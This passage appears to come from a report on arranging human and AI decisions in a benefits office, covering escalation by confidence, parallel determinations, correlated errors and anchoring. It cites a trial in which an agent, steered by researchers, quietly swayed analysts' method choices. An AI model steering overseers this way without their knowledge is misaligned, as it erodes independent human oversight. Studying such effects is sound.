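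The broader literature on people working with AI shows the same ordering as these data. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller group of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. The experiments varied enormously, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction with only small human checks, so the averages are a poor guide to any one office. But Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024 with mostly older AI systems and an almost entirely different set of studies.

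### Letting the AI decide only some cases

Both reanalyses by Berger and colleagues treat every case alike. An office could instead use escalation by confidence, in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) compared this with AI advice and full automation in an online experiment. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the AI. The researchers first measured *V*(*x*), the probability that a person decides correctly after learning that the AI puts the chance of truth at *x*. If the AI's estimates are well calibrated, its own decision is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The AI should therefore decide alone when that probability exceeds *V*(*x*), and people should decide otherwise. Agarwal and colleagues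 call *V* a sufficient statistic because, if people's accuracy depends only on the estimate they see, this curve is enough to find the best arrangement without testing every possibility.

When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgment helped. When the AI was confident, with estimates below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to follow it than to decide for themselves. The researchers then tested several arrangements on new participants.

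| Arrangement | Accuracy | Average human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| AI advice on every statement | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest unaided | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Escalation by confidence was more accurate than AI advice and took less than half as much human time. Showing people the AI's estimate in the uncertain cases made almost no difference. Advice did poorly mainly because participants overrated their own judgement; 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. In the researchers' model, correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1 points.

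The experiment did not include a parallel determination, but Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the best possible rule for combining a participant's answer with the AI's estimate would be 75.3% accurate, barely above the 74.9% from escalation by confidence. When the AI was confident, a participant's disagreement carried too little information to justify overruling it, so having someone read those cases would have been largely wasted effort.

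This is a serious argument against parallel determinations, but it has limits. The participants had already seen the AI's estimate when they answered, and the calculation leaves out any further person, who might bring new evidence to a dispute. If errors were independent, a tie-break by a second participant would be about 79% accurate. In *Beyond AI advice*, the same kind of calculation overestimated accuracy by about four points. A similar shortfall here would leave the tie-break at about 75%, which is no better than escalation by confidence and takes three times as many human readings. The participants were also weak judges, since calling every statement true would have been right 65% of the time. Disagreement from a trained officer should therefore be more informative than disagreement from these participants.

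A second study of fact-checking reached a similar result with a better AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had an AI check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, and a majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. When people took over only the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, accuracy rose to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when those people could see the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its verdict. Showing them the verdict and the AI's confidence made them rely too much on the AI. The benefit of assistance disappeared as the raters gained practice, so an office would have to keep checking whether assistance still helped.

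Jain and colleagues chose the confidence cut-off that worked best on the same sentences they used to measure the improvement, which makes the improvement look slightly larger than it would be on new sentences. Their figures also imply that about 125 of the roughly 205 errors left at 89.3% accuracy were mistakes in high-confidence AI answers that no person had checked. A parallel determination might have caught some of them, but someone would have had to read another 1,638 sentences.

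### Whether the person still adds accuracy

As AI improves, there are fewer cases in which a person is likely to do better. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web search. They predicted an accuracy of 86.4% for the AI alone, 83.0% for AI advice on every statement, and 86.7% for the best form of escalation by confidence, which would still give people 14% of the statements. They ran no new experiment and assumed that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they had to GPT-4o's. Sol's accuracy may well be higher than these figures, because when the researchers checked 20 of its apparent mistakes, they attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

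Whether a person can add accuracy depends partly on what they know and partly on how well the arrangement uses it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which an assisted person would never do worse than the AI alone if they combined the AI's information with their own perfectly. But people may treat the AI's answer as new evidence when it rests largely on facts they have already considered, an error called correlation neglect. In the model, a sufficiently capable AI then does better alone than an assisted person. If the two rely on nearly the same information, this happens as soon as the AI is more accurate than the person working without help. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) similarly uses the AI's capability and the overlap in information to predict whether assistance will help, do harm or be worse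 than automation.

In a parallel determination, the officer does not have to combine the two answers, so this mistake cannot arise at the first stage. But officers still need relevant knowledge that the AI lacks. Without it, they will mostly be wrong when they disagree with the AI, and the office will pay for reviews that usually confirm the AI's answer. In the forklift case, neither the officer nor the AI supplied the useful information, which came from the maintenance log that the senior officers obtained during the review.

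### Which arrangement to choose

Berger and colleagues offer two rules. An office that uses one person per case should adopt the tie-break if the errors it prevents are worth more than the extra readings. An office that uses a panel should adopt it if the AI is at least as accurate as the average member. Both rules compare the tie-break only with human decisions, so an office that could lawfully let the AI decide also needs to compare it with the AI alone.

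Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, propose assigning the AI's role according to how risky and complex the task is. An office can use risk to judge how much a mistake matters, but not which arrangement will lead to fewer mistakes. To find that out, it needs officers and the AI to decide the same past claims separately, and reviewers to settle a sample of the cases where they disagree.

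| What the office finds | Arrangement to try first |
|---|---|
| Two people already decide every case, and the AI is at least as accurate as either | Parallel determination, with the AI replacing one of them |
| Officers and the AI are similarly accurate but err on different cases, reviewers settle disputes well, and mistakes are costly | Parallel determination |
| Officers are right in most disputes, or no good reviewer is available | AI advice, perhaps showing the evidence without the verdict |
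| The AI is more accurate overall, but people do better when its confidence is low | Escalation by confidence, with blind checks on the confident cases |
| The AI is more accurate and reviewers overrule it wrongly at least as often as rightly | AI alone, with blind checks and a right of appeal |
| The AI is less accurate, and neither its advice nor its disagreements improve the final decisions | Officer alone |

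AI advice may also be enough where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. If an officer is deciding which of two teams should handle a letter, a wrong choice delays the letter by a day, which is too little harm to justify the effort of a second reading. The office should still test the advice against its officers' unaided decisions, since people can follow bad advice or reject good advice.

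### Reasons to keep a human decision

When the AI alone would be more accurate, the main remaining reason to have a human decide is accountability. Berger and colleagues argue that a person, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically responsible for a decision, that the public prefers human judgement in serious matters, and that laws often require it.

A parallel determination guarantees approval by a person who has judged the case independently. An officer who read the file and wrote "deny" before seeing the AI's answer can give reasons for the refusal, while one who clicked "accept" on the AI's proposal may have none. But having someone to answer for a mistake does not prevent it. If the officer and the AI both wrongly refuse the warehouse worker, she still goes without the benefit, even though she knows who is responsible.

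Accountability can also reduce accuracy. With GPT-5.6 Sol, having a person make every decision with AI advice is predicted to produce 3.4 more wrong answers per hundred than letting the AI decide. An office may reasonably accept those extra errors, but it should know the figure and be able to defend its choice to the people who receive the wrong answers.

Separate human decisions also offer some protection against changes that a test on past cases cannot reveal. If a redesigned form causes the AI to misread every resignation as a dismissal, disagreements between the human and the AI will jump within days. An AI deciding alone could keep making the mistake until the appeals came in. Blind checks on a sample of claims would give much the same warning for less work, but would correct only the sampled claims. Berger and colleagues add that deciding without help may keep people's skills from fading,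 which is plausible but cannot be tested with their data.

None of these reasons requires an officer to decide every claim. An office worried mainly about wrongful refusals could let the AI grant benefits and require a separate human decision before any refusal. It would also have to send officers some claims that the AI would grant, because otherwise they would know the AI's answer on every file they received.

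## Why two separate judgements still make the same mistakes

An officer who cannot see the AI's answer cannot copy it, but both can still be wrong about the same claim. An office can use software to keep the decisions separate, so that neither decider sees the other's answer, but it cannot enforce independence between their errors. Errors are independent when knowing that one decider erred on a claim does not change the chance that the other did, and this depends on which claims each gets wrong.

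### Easy and hard claims

Suppose that 80% of an office's claims are easy and 20% are hard. The officer and the AI are each wrong on 2% of the easy claims and 42% of the hard ones, which comes to 10% overall. They work separately, and within each group their errors are independent. This is what happens to 10,000 claims:

| | Claims | Officer wrong | AI wrong | Both wrong | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
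| Easy | 8,000 | 160 | 160 | 3 | 314 |
| Hard | 2,000 | 840 | 840 | 353 | 974 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 356 | 1,288 |

If the errors were independent across all claims, the officer and the AI would both be wrong on 100 claims, or 1%. They are in fact both wrong on 356, or 3.56%, although neither influenced the other. Of the claims that the officer gets wrong, 84% are hard, and the AI often gets hard claims wrong too. The AI therefore errs on 35.6% of the claims that the officer gets wrong, compared with 10% of all claims. The error correlation ρ is about 0.28.

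Three-quarters of the disputes are hard claims as well, which helps to explain why reviewers do worse on disputes than on ordinary cases.

### The general result

Engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s. They hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote, a method called N-version programming. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out how often such programs would fail together.

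They imagined all the programs that teams might write for a given task. For each input *x*, the difficulty θ(*x*) is the share of those programs that would fail on it. Two programs picked at random both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the two judgements failed independently, the chance of both failing would equal the squared average. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another, and it can never be negative. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the failures are independent only if every input that occurs in practice is equally difficult. In the claims example, the squared average is 1% and the variance is 2.56% (0.8 × 0.08² + 0.2 × 0.32²), for a total of 3.56%.

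The effect can be proportionally much larger when errors are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which programs fail on 0.58% of inputs on average. If they failed independently, two of them would fail together on 0.0034% of inputs, but in the example they do so on 0.37%, about 110 times as often.

Language models show the same pattern. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 models to estimate quantities. After subtracting a model's average error on each question, the researchers found that the remaining errors in its repeated answers were essentially uncorrelated. But different models' average errors on each question had a correlation of about 0.65, using measures that limit the influence of extreme values. Asking again removed the random part of the error but left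 the part that came from the question.

### Deciders of different kinds

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that an input is equally difficult for both programs. That is a reasonable description of two officers with the same training, but less so of an officer and an AI. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each method have its own difficulty, θ_A and θ_B. The formula becomes

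chance that both fail = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and both methods are then wrong on the same case less often than they would be if their errors were independent.

Suppose the officer is wrong on 42% of the claims with long, conflicting statements, and the AI is wrong on 42% of the claims with handwritten documents. Each kind makes up 20% of claims, no claim is of both kinds, and each decider is wrong on 2% of everything else. Each is still wrong on 10% of claims overall, but they are now both wrong on only 0.36% of claims, a tenth of the earlier figure. If the two kinds overlapped as often as chance would produce, both would be wrong on exactly 1% of claims.

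Littlewood and Miller showed that a negative covariance is possible in theory, but Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming one in a real system. Even with a positive covariance, a mixed pair's joint error is never higher than the average for two pairs that each use a single method. However, Littlewood and colleagues note that mixing methods can make the result worse in a majority vote of three, such as a tie-break.

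### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only once it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million test cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

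Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that this would have happened on only about 126. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. The test statistic for independence was 100.5, and any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

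About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always with rounded numbers. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero degrees but forgot 180. These mistakes happened because some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong, not because of the specification, which the researchers had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

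Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students criticised the result. They argued that the programs were small, the testing was inadequate and the students had worked too casually. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before accepting the programs.

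In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that counting identical faults does not test independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no such test in the UCLA group's publications. A NASA experiment with 20 programs, which used a development method close to the UCLA group's, did test independence and also rejected it.

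The reply is convincing on independence but less complete on how far the result extends, since all these experiments used students and fairly small programs. Knight and Leveson had limited their original conclusion to the program they studied. They did report that one participant with more than ten years' professional experience had written a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a student with none.

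Duplication reduced failures on average in the experiment. Majority votes of three programs failed on about 0.004% of cases, compared with 0.07% for single programs. But according to Littlewood and colleagues, some of those trios were less reliable than some single programs, so a particular system is not guaranteed the average improvement.

Different mistakes can lead to the same wrong answer, especially when the decision is yes or no. An officer may deny a woman's claim because he thinks failing brakes are not good cause for resigning, while the AI denies it because it overlooked the email in which she reported them.

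### Where shared mistakes come from

The simplest cause of shared mistakes is an incomplete file. In the forklift case, neither the officer nor the AI had the maintenance log. When a missing document would reverse the conclusion, two careful readers of the remaining papers are likely to make the same mistake, and a more capable AI may not help. The rearrest predictions reanalysed by Berger and colleagues may show a milder version of this problem. The AI was a regression on age and prior crimes, and its answers matched people's slightly more closely than people's answers matched each other. People given a short criminal history probably relied on much the same facts.

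An AI trained on an office's past decisions can learn the office's mistakes. If officers have for years wrongly refused claims from workers who reported a danger only by word of mouth, the AI will probably refuse them too. Testing the AI on past claims may not reveal the problem, because if the office treats its past decisions as the correct answers, it will count both the officers' mistake and the AI's as correct.

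*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured a similar effect by using one language model's answers to mark those of others. Models that were less accurate than the marker appeared better than they were, especially if they came from the same company. But bad answer keys do not explain everything. The study of quantity estimates flagged 5.5% of its questions as possibly having a wrong reference answer, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

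A misleading cue can also affect both deciders. For example, the employer's form might have "left voluntarily" at the top, with the reason for leaving only in an attachment. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people and language models on everyday reasoning problems, and found cases where changing a single word or the framing led both to make mistakes. In 15 of 22 combinations of problem type and format, the answers of one small model, Gemma 4 12B, correlated with individual people's answers as closely as people's answers did with each other. The participants were not very accurate, and trained officers may be harder to mislead.

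Some applicants mislead on purpose. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested whether people and AI models could recognise forged photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes. They paired 200 real pictures of damaged goods, receipts and similar evidence with 1,200 AI-generated versions, and showed them to 136 members of the public and four AI models. On fakes from the most convincing image generator, people were right 48.5% of the time and the AI models detected an average of 5.9%.

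If people missed 51.5% of these fakes and the AI missed 94.1%, both must have missed at least 45.6%, even if their errors overlapped as little as possible, because the two shares add up to 145.6%. An office using this pair would accept nearly half of these forgeries without a review. Newer AI models may detect more of them, but newer image generators may also produce fakes that are harder to detect. An applicant can also test a forged document on a public chatbot before submitting it.

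An officer who consults a language model may make a similar mistake to the AI's, even though the human decision is meant to be separate. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a statement was true or an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Without help, groups of three people correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got wrong. When people first saw Sonnet's three best candidate answers with short reasons, the share fell to 20.6%.

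People's overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without help and 61.7% with it. But the share of questions that both they and the model got wrong rose from 22% to about 28%. A manager who checked only the officers' accuracy would miss this increase. The comparison was not a controlled trial, so differences between the groups could account for some of the change. Using a chatbot from another company would probably reduce the number of shared errors, but the evidence on language models suggests that many would remain.

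### How strongly errors are correlated

Berger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. In five of the six datasets, people agreed with each other more than with the AI. The median difference in kappa ranged from 0.09 for faked videos to 0.70 for the geopolitical forecasts from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. In the sixth dataset, on rearrest, people agreed more with the AI than with each other, by a median of 0.03. In all six, people and AI agreed more often than their accuracies alone would produce.

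High agreement can also be a sign of accuracy. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study in which nearly 4,000 people took a face-recognition test. Facial-recognition systems agreed most with the people who scored highest. An office that replaces an officer with a more accurate one may therefore see more agreement without more shared mistakes.

There is more evidence on language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined two public collections of multiple-choice results, one covering 349 models and the other 71. When two models in the smaller collection were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they picked wrong answers at random. In the larger collection, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. Accurate models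 also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge whether the same claims were true, and used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The table shows their results alongside those of the two studies that included people.

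| Study | Task | Correlation, human and AI | Correlation, two AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Judging facts, deception and unsafe plans | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Tan and colleagues | Recognising forged photographs | 0.26 to 0.34 | 0.66 to 0.84 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasting events | Not measured | 0.74 to 0.82 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Judging whether claims are true | Not measured | 0.26 to 0.42 |

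These figures are not strictly comparable. For example, the forecasting study correlated the sizes of the errors, while Shi and colleagues recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong. Their 0.41 is the same measure as ρ, and it is much higher than the 0.15 implied by the averages in *Beyond AI advice*. This may be partly because they pooled eight sets of questions of unequal difficulty, which raises the correlation just as mixing easy and hard claims does. But an office's caseload also mixes easy and hard claims, so it would be unwise to plan for 0.15 without measuring the correlation.

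In both studies that included people, a person and an AI shared fewer errors than two AI models did. This is a good reason to keep a person as one of the two deciders, provided the person is accurate enough. In the study by Shi and colleagues, at least one decider was right 78% to 79% of the time when a person was paired with a model, compared with 75% when two models were paired.

Adding more AI models is a poor substitute for independent judgement. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that one model made nearly the same errors each time it answered, and that different models still shared many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Gorbett and colleagues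 cite a finding that a panel of nine leading AI judges provides about as much independent information as two.

Different types of AI can make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues studied JEV, an AI judge that returns only probabilities, without written reasoning, and found that it was rarely the only AI judge to make a given mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between judges of this type and ordinary language models. The paper suggests several causes, including overly literal reading, unstated conventions and similar training, but its data could not separate them.

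### What lowers shared error

Using an AI that makes different mistakes from the officers can help, but some of the benefit may be lost if that AI is less accurate. In the easy-and-hard example, with a review that is wrong on 5% of disputes, the final error is 4.2%. Suppose the office switches to an AI that is wrong on 20% of claims but makes its errors independently of the officer. The share of claims both get wrong falls from 3.56% to 2%, and the final error falls to 3.3%. However, the share of claims needing review doubles from 12.9% to 26%. If the new AI were wrong on more than about 26% of claims, the office would make more wrong decisions than with the original AI.

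Gorbett and colleagues found this kind of limit when they paired models from different families. The error correlation fell from 0.36 for same-family pairs to 0.26, but both models still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another way of reading the models' verdicts, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims that both models accepted rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so testing the particular pair is far more useful than choosing by brand.

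*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similarly small gain from choosing models for their diversity. Majority votes of five models chosen this way gave 14.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 15.4 for otherwise similar groups that answered the same number of questions. When the researchers required four of the five models to agree, there was no clear difference between the two kinds of group.

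Asking an AI to think differently is easy but unreliable. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested prompts that told language models to anticipate human errors, argue against the obvious answer or concentrate on different information. Several prompts changed the correlation between human and AI forecasting errors, but only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task turned it from positive to negative.

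An office has more control over how it trains the AI. It can train it on claims that reviewers have investigated in full, instead of on every past decision, so that the AI is less likely to learn the officers' habits. It can also avoid giving the officer and the AI the same detailed checklist. If that checklist omits verbal complaints, for example, both will overlook them. The officer and the AI can follow different steps as long as they apply the same legal test. Knight and Leveson made a related criticism of the UCLA experiment, whose 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms and so left the programmers little room to differ.

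Giving the human and the AI different evidence may help most, because changing the model or method cannot supply a fact that is missing from the file. Littlewood and colleagues describe aircraft that estimate the same speed or altitude with instruments based on different physical principles. They also describe Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step, so the copies rarely reached exactly the same state together. This small difference in inputs let the system survive 82% of the failures caused by software. Different inputs still do not guarantee independence, because the designers of the two systems may find the same situations difficult.

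In a benefits office, the officer might telephone the claimant while the AI works from payroll records. If the claimant lies on the call, the AI does not receive the lie. If the payroll records are wrong, the officer may learn this from the claimant. Under the basic procedure, a note of the call goes into the AI's copy of the file. This avoids disputes over missing information, but it also gives the AI any lie the claimant told.

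### Different evidence or a different question

The main objection to giving the deciders different evidence is that they may no longer be answering the same question. Payroll records can show when the woman stopped work and how much she earned, but not whether her brakes were failing. An AI with only those records cannot judge whether she had good cause to resign. At best, it can estimate how often people with similar work histories had good cause. If it disagrees with the officer, that reveals little about her case, and any agreement between them gives false reassurance.

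Two altimeters that work on different principles avoid this problem because each measures altitude. A fuel gauge's errors may be entirely independent of an altimeter's, but a fuel gauge can't be used to check altitude. An office can test its evidence in the same way by asking whether each decider could use the material they have to reach and justify an answer under the legal rule. On their own, the payroll records fail that test. Repair invoices from the company that serviced the forklift might pass it, even if the officer has only the claimant's account and the emails.

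A workable compromise is to give both deciders the documents the question requires, and give one of them an additional source that bears directly on the question. The reviewers should see everything, so they can tell whether a disagreement came from the extra source or from a different reading of the same documents. The office can try this on past claims first. The change is worth keeping if it prevents enough errors that both deciders would have made to justify the additional disagreements.

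## Keeping the human and AI decisions separate in daily work

The officer and the AI will share many more mistakes if the officer has some idea of the AI's answer before deciding. An officer can get that idea without opening the answer. A one-line summary at the top of the file may be enough.

### Rules for a working office

1. Fix the question and the evidence before anyone answers. The system numbers each version of the file, and both deciders work from the same version, apart from any source the office has deliberately given to only one of them. If the employer's reply arrives late, it goes into both copies and both decide again.
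2. Lock the officer's answer before showing the AI's. The officer enters "grant" or "deny" with a sentence or two of reasons, and can correct a slip until the software compares the answers. Any later change of mind sends the claim to full review.
3. Keep AI summaries, scores and rankings out of the officer's file if they reveal an answer.
4. Log every time someone opens the AI's answer, with the name, the claim and the time. If an officer opens it before answering, a different officer decides the claim.
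5. Bar officers from using outside AI tools to decide claims, or make them record the tool, the question and the reply. A ban is hard to enforce when everyone has a phone, so a record that officers will actually keep may be more useful.

The third rule is the easiest to break by accident. In the forklift case, the summary "claimant left after a dispute with her manager" suggests "deny" without mentioning a decision. A draft refusal letter saved in the file does the same, as does a queue that puts doubtful claims last. Several hints together may be worse than one. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people answered first, then saw predictions from a panel of AI models, and often changed their answers to follow a unanimous panel.

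An office can test a summary by giving it to a few staff without the rest of the file and asking them to guess the AI's answer. If the AI grants 70% of claims, someone who always guesses "grant" will be right 70% of the time. If staff do clearly better than that, the summary reveals the AI's answer.

If some AI material has to stay in the file, it should at least be labeled as such. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) showed four radiologists mammograms that a first reader had already marked. The radiologists corrected the first reader's mistakes in 13.6% of cases when they did not know whether the marks came from an AI or a colleague, and in 19.1% when they did.

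### What people do when they see the AI's view

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial at the AI company Anthropic that tested whether professionals can look at an AI's opinion and still make up their own minds, as many would say they can. Fifty analysts used an AI agent, Claude Code, to work out whether an advice programme had made farms more productive. They had to make four choices of method, each between two defensible options, such as measuring crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. For each choice, the agent was randomly assigned an option to favour, without the analysts' knowledge, and argued honestly for it.

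The analysts took the agent's side in 86% of these decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments to justify their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The coin tosses for the four choices also correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations to expand or end the programme, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. A separate coin toss set the agent's view on the recommendation itself, but its direct effect was smaller and not statistically significant.

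Forming a view first gave analysts limited protection against the agent's influence. According to the German news site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), analysts who had already taken a position switched sides 60% of the time when the agent opposed it, 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed.

A benefits office should not expect the same percentages. None of these choices had a right answer, so switching was not necessarily a mistake, and the agent had instructions to argue for one side. A bare "deny" on a screen is also probably less persuasive than an hour of conversation. But an agent without such instructions is still not neutral. KIberblick reports that such an agent picked the same five options in 91% of test runs, so officers who all consulted it would tend to lean the same way.

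The next study, unlike the previous one, used cases with known correct answers. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, over a third of them final-year students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The physicians read that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. In fact, the researchers lowered its accuracy during the session, from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the second ten, 50% on the third and zero on the last. For those last ten, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording than the sound.

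Half the physicians saw the AI's answer before they classified each sound. The other half classified it unaided, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The group that answered first was no more accurate overall, and in the last block it was less accurate, at 52% compared with 65% for the other group. Only 12.5% of the physicians mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes.

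This result conflicts with the two experiments on legal judgements in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, where answering first helped. However, the physicians' unaided first answers showed no significant decline in accuracy from block to block; the harm came when they revised those answers. In a parallel determination the first answer is binding, so the officer cannot replace a correct answer with the AI's wrong one.

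In the last block, the AI was wrong on every recording, so if the decisions had been kept separate, each correct first answer would have disagreed with it and gone to review. The first answers were right more than 58% of the time, so most of the recordings would have been reviewed, and the rest would have gone out as joint errors.

Binding answers would also have exposed the malfunction. If the physicians had been right 75% of the time throughout, with errors independent of the AI's, the disagreement rate would have risen from 30% in the first block to 75% in the last. Any manager would have noticed that increase, even if no physician did.

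The physicians did, however, become less confident in their first answers as the session went on, even though those answers were no less accurate. They had seen the AI contradict them on earlier recordings and may have begun to doubt themselves rather than the AI. An officer who sees the AI's answer after each locked decision could also lose confidence, and would learn to predict the AI's answers. It is safer to give officers feedback from full reviews, which establish the correct answer, than to show them how each decision compares with the AI's.

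### Why officers might guess the AI's answer

Hiding the AI's answer stops officers from copying it, but they can still guess it. They have a reason to guess if a disagreement brings them extra paperwork or a call from a senior colleague.

Suppose an officer thinks there is a 70% chance that a claim should be granted, but is 90% sure that the AI will deny it. Entering "grant" rather than "deny" raises the chance of being right from 30% to 70%. It also raises the chance of a dispute from 10% to 90%. The officer gains 40 points on one count and loses 80 on the other, so it pays to enter "deny" if avoiding a dispute matters more than half as much as being right. In general, if *p* is the officer's confidence in an answer and *a* is the chance that the AI will give the opposite one, the honest answer pays only when

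(2*p* − 1) × value of being right > (2*a* − 1) × cost of a dispute

The condition always holds when the officer expects the AI to agree. The pressure affects the claims where an independent answer is most useful.

Guessing can also save the work of reading the file. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that even a perfectly informed and rational person who can see AI advice will sometimes accept it from an AI less accurate than they are. The person accepts whenever

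AI's accuracy ≥ person's accuracy − effort / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

If the reward and the penalty are each worth 1 and the effort counts as a loss of 0.2, the person will defer to an AI that is up to ten percentage points worse.

### What copying does to the 10,000 claims

In the earlier example, the officer and the AI are each independently wrong on 10% of claims, and the review is wrong on 5% of disputes. Suppose the officer gives the AI's answer on a random 30% of claims, after either seeing it or guessing it correctly.

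The officer and the AI are both wrong on 70 of the 7,000 claims that the officer still decides separately, and they disagree on 1,260. On the other 3,000, the AI is wrong 300 times, the officer makes the same error each time, and they never disagree.

| | No copying | Copying on 30% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Joint errors | 100 (1%) | 370 (3.7%) |
| Claims sent to review | 1,800 (18%) | 1,260 (12.6%) |
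| Wrong decisions after review | 190 | 433 |
| Staff time, in readings | 19,000 | 16,300 |

Wrong decisions more than double, while the officer's accuracy stays the same and the review team has less to do. When the officer copies the AI's answer, the AI in effect decides the claim alone, though the office still pays for the officer's time. If *c* is the share of claims copied, the final error rate is (1 − *c*)(*b* + *rD*) + *c* × *e_A*, a weighted average of the error rates of the parallel determination and the AI alone.

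Officers would probably copy the AI's decision when they were unsure, which adds more joint errors than copying at random. In the example with easy and hard claims, copying on 1,000 hard claims adds about 244 joint errors, because the AI is wrong on 42% of them. Copying on 1,000 claims picked at random adds about 64.

### When managers reward agreement

A clear example of staff under pressure to match an algorithm comes from American health insurance. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used software to predict how long patients would need to stay in a nursing home. According to the Online Journalism Awards entry for an investigation by the news outlet STAT, the company set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and staff who strayed from the predictions risked losing their jobs. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it does not use the tool to decide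 coverage and that a lawsuit over the tool has no merit.

NaviHealth's staff could see the predictions, so this was not a parallel determination, and the reports do not measure how many decisions the target changed. The case still shows how a company can call an algorithm "a guide" and then leave staff little freedom to depart from it. A benefits office could accidentally restrict its officers in the same way by charting each officer's disputes every month.

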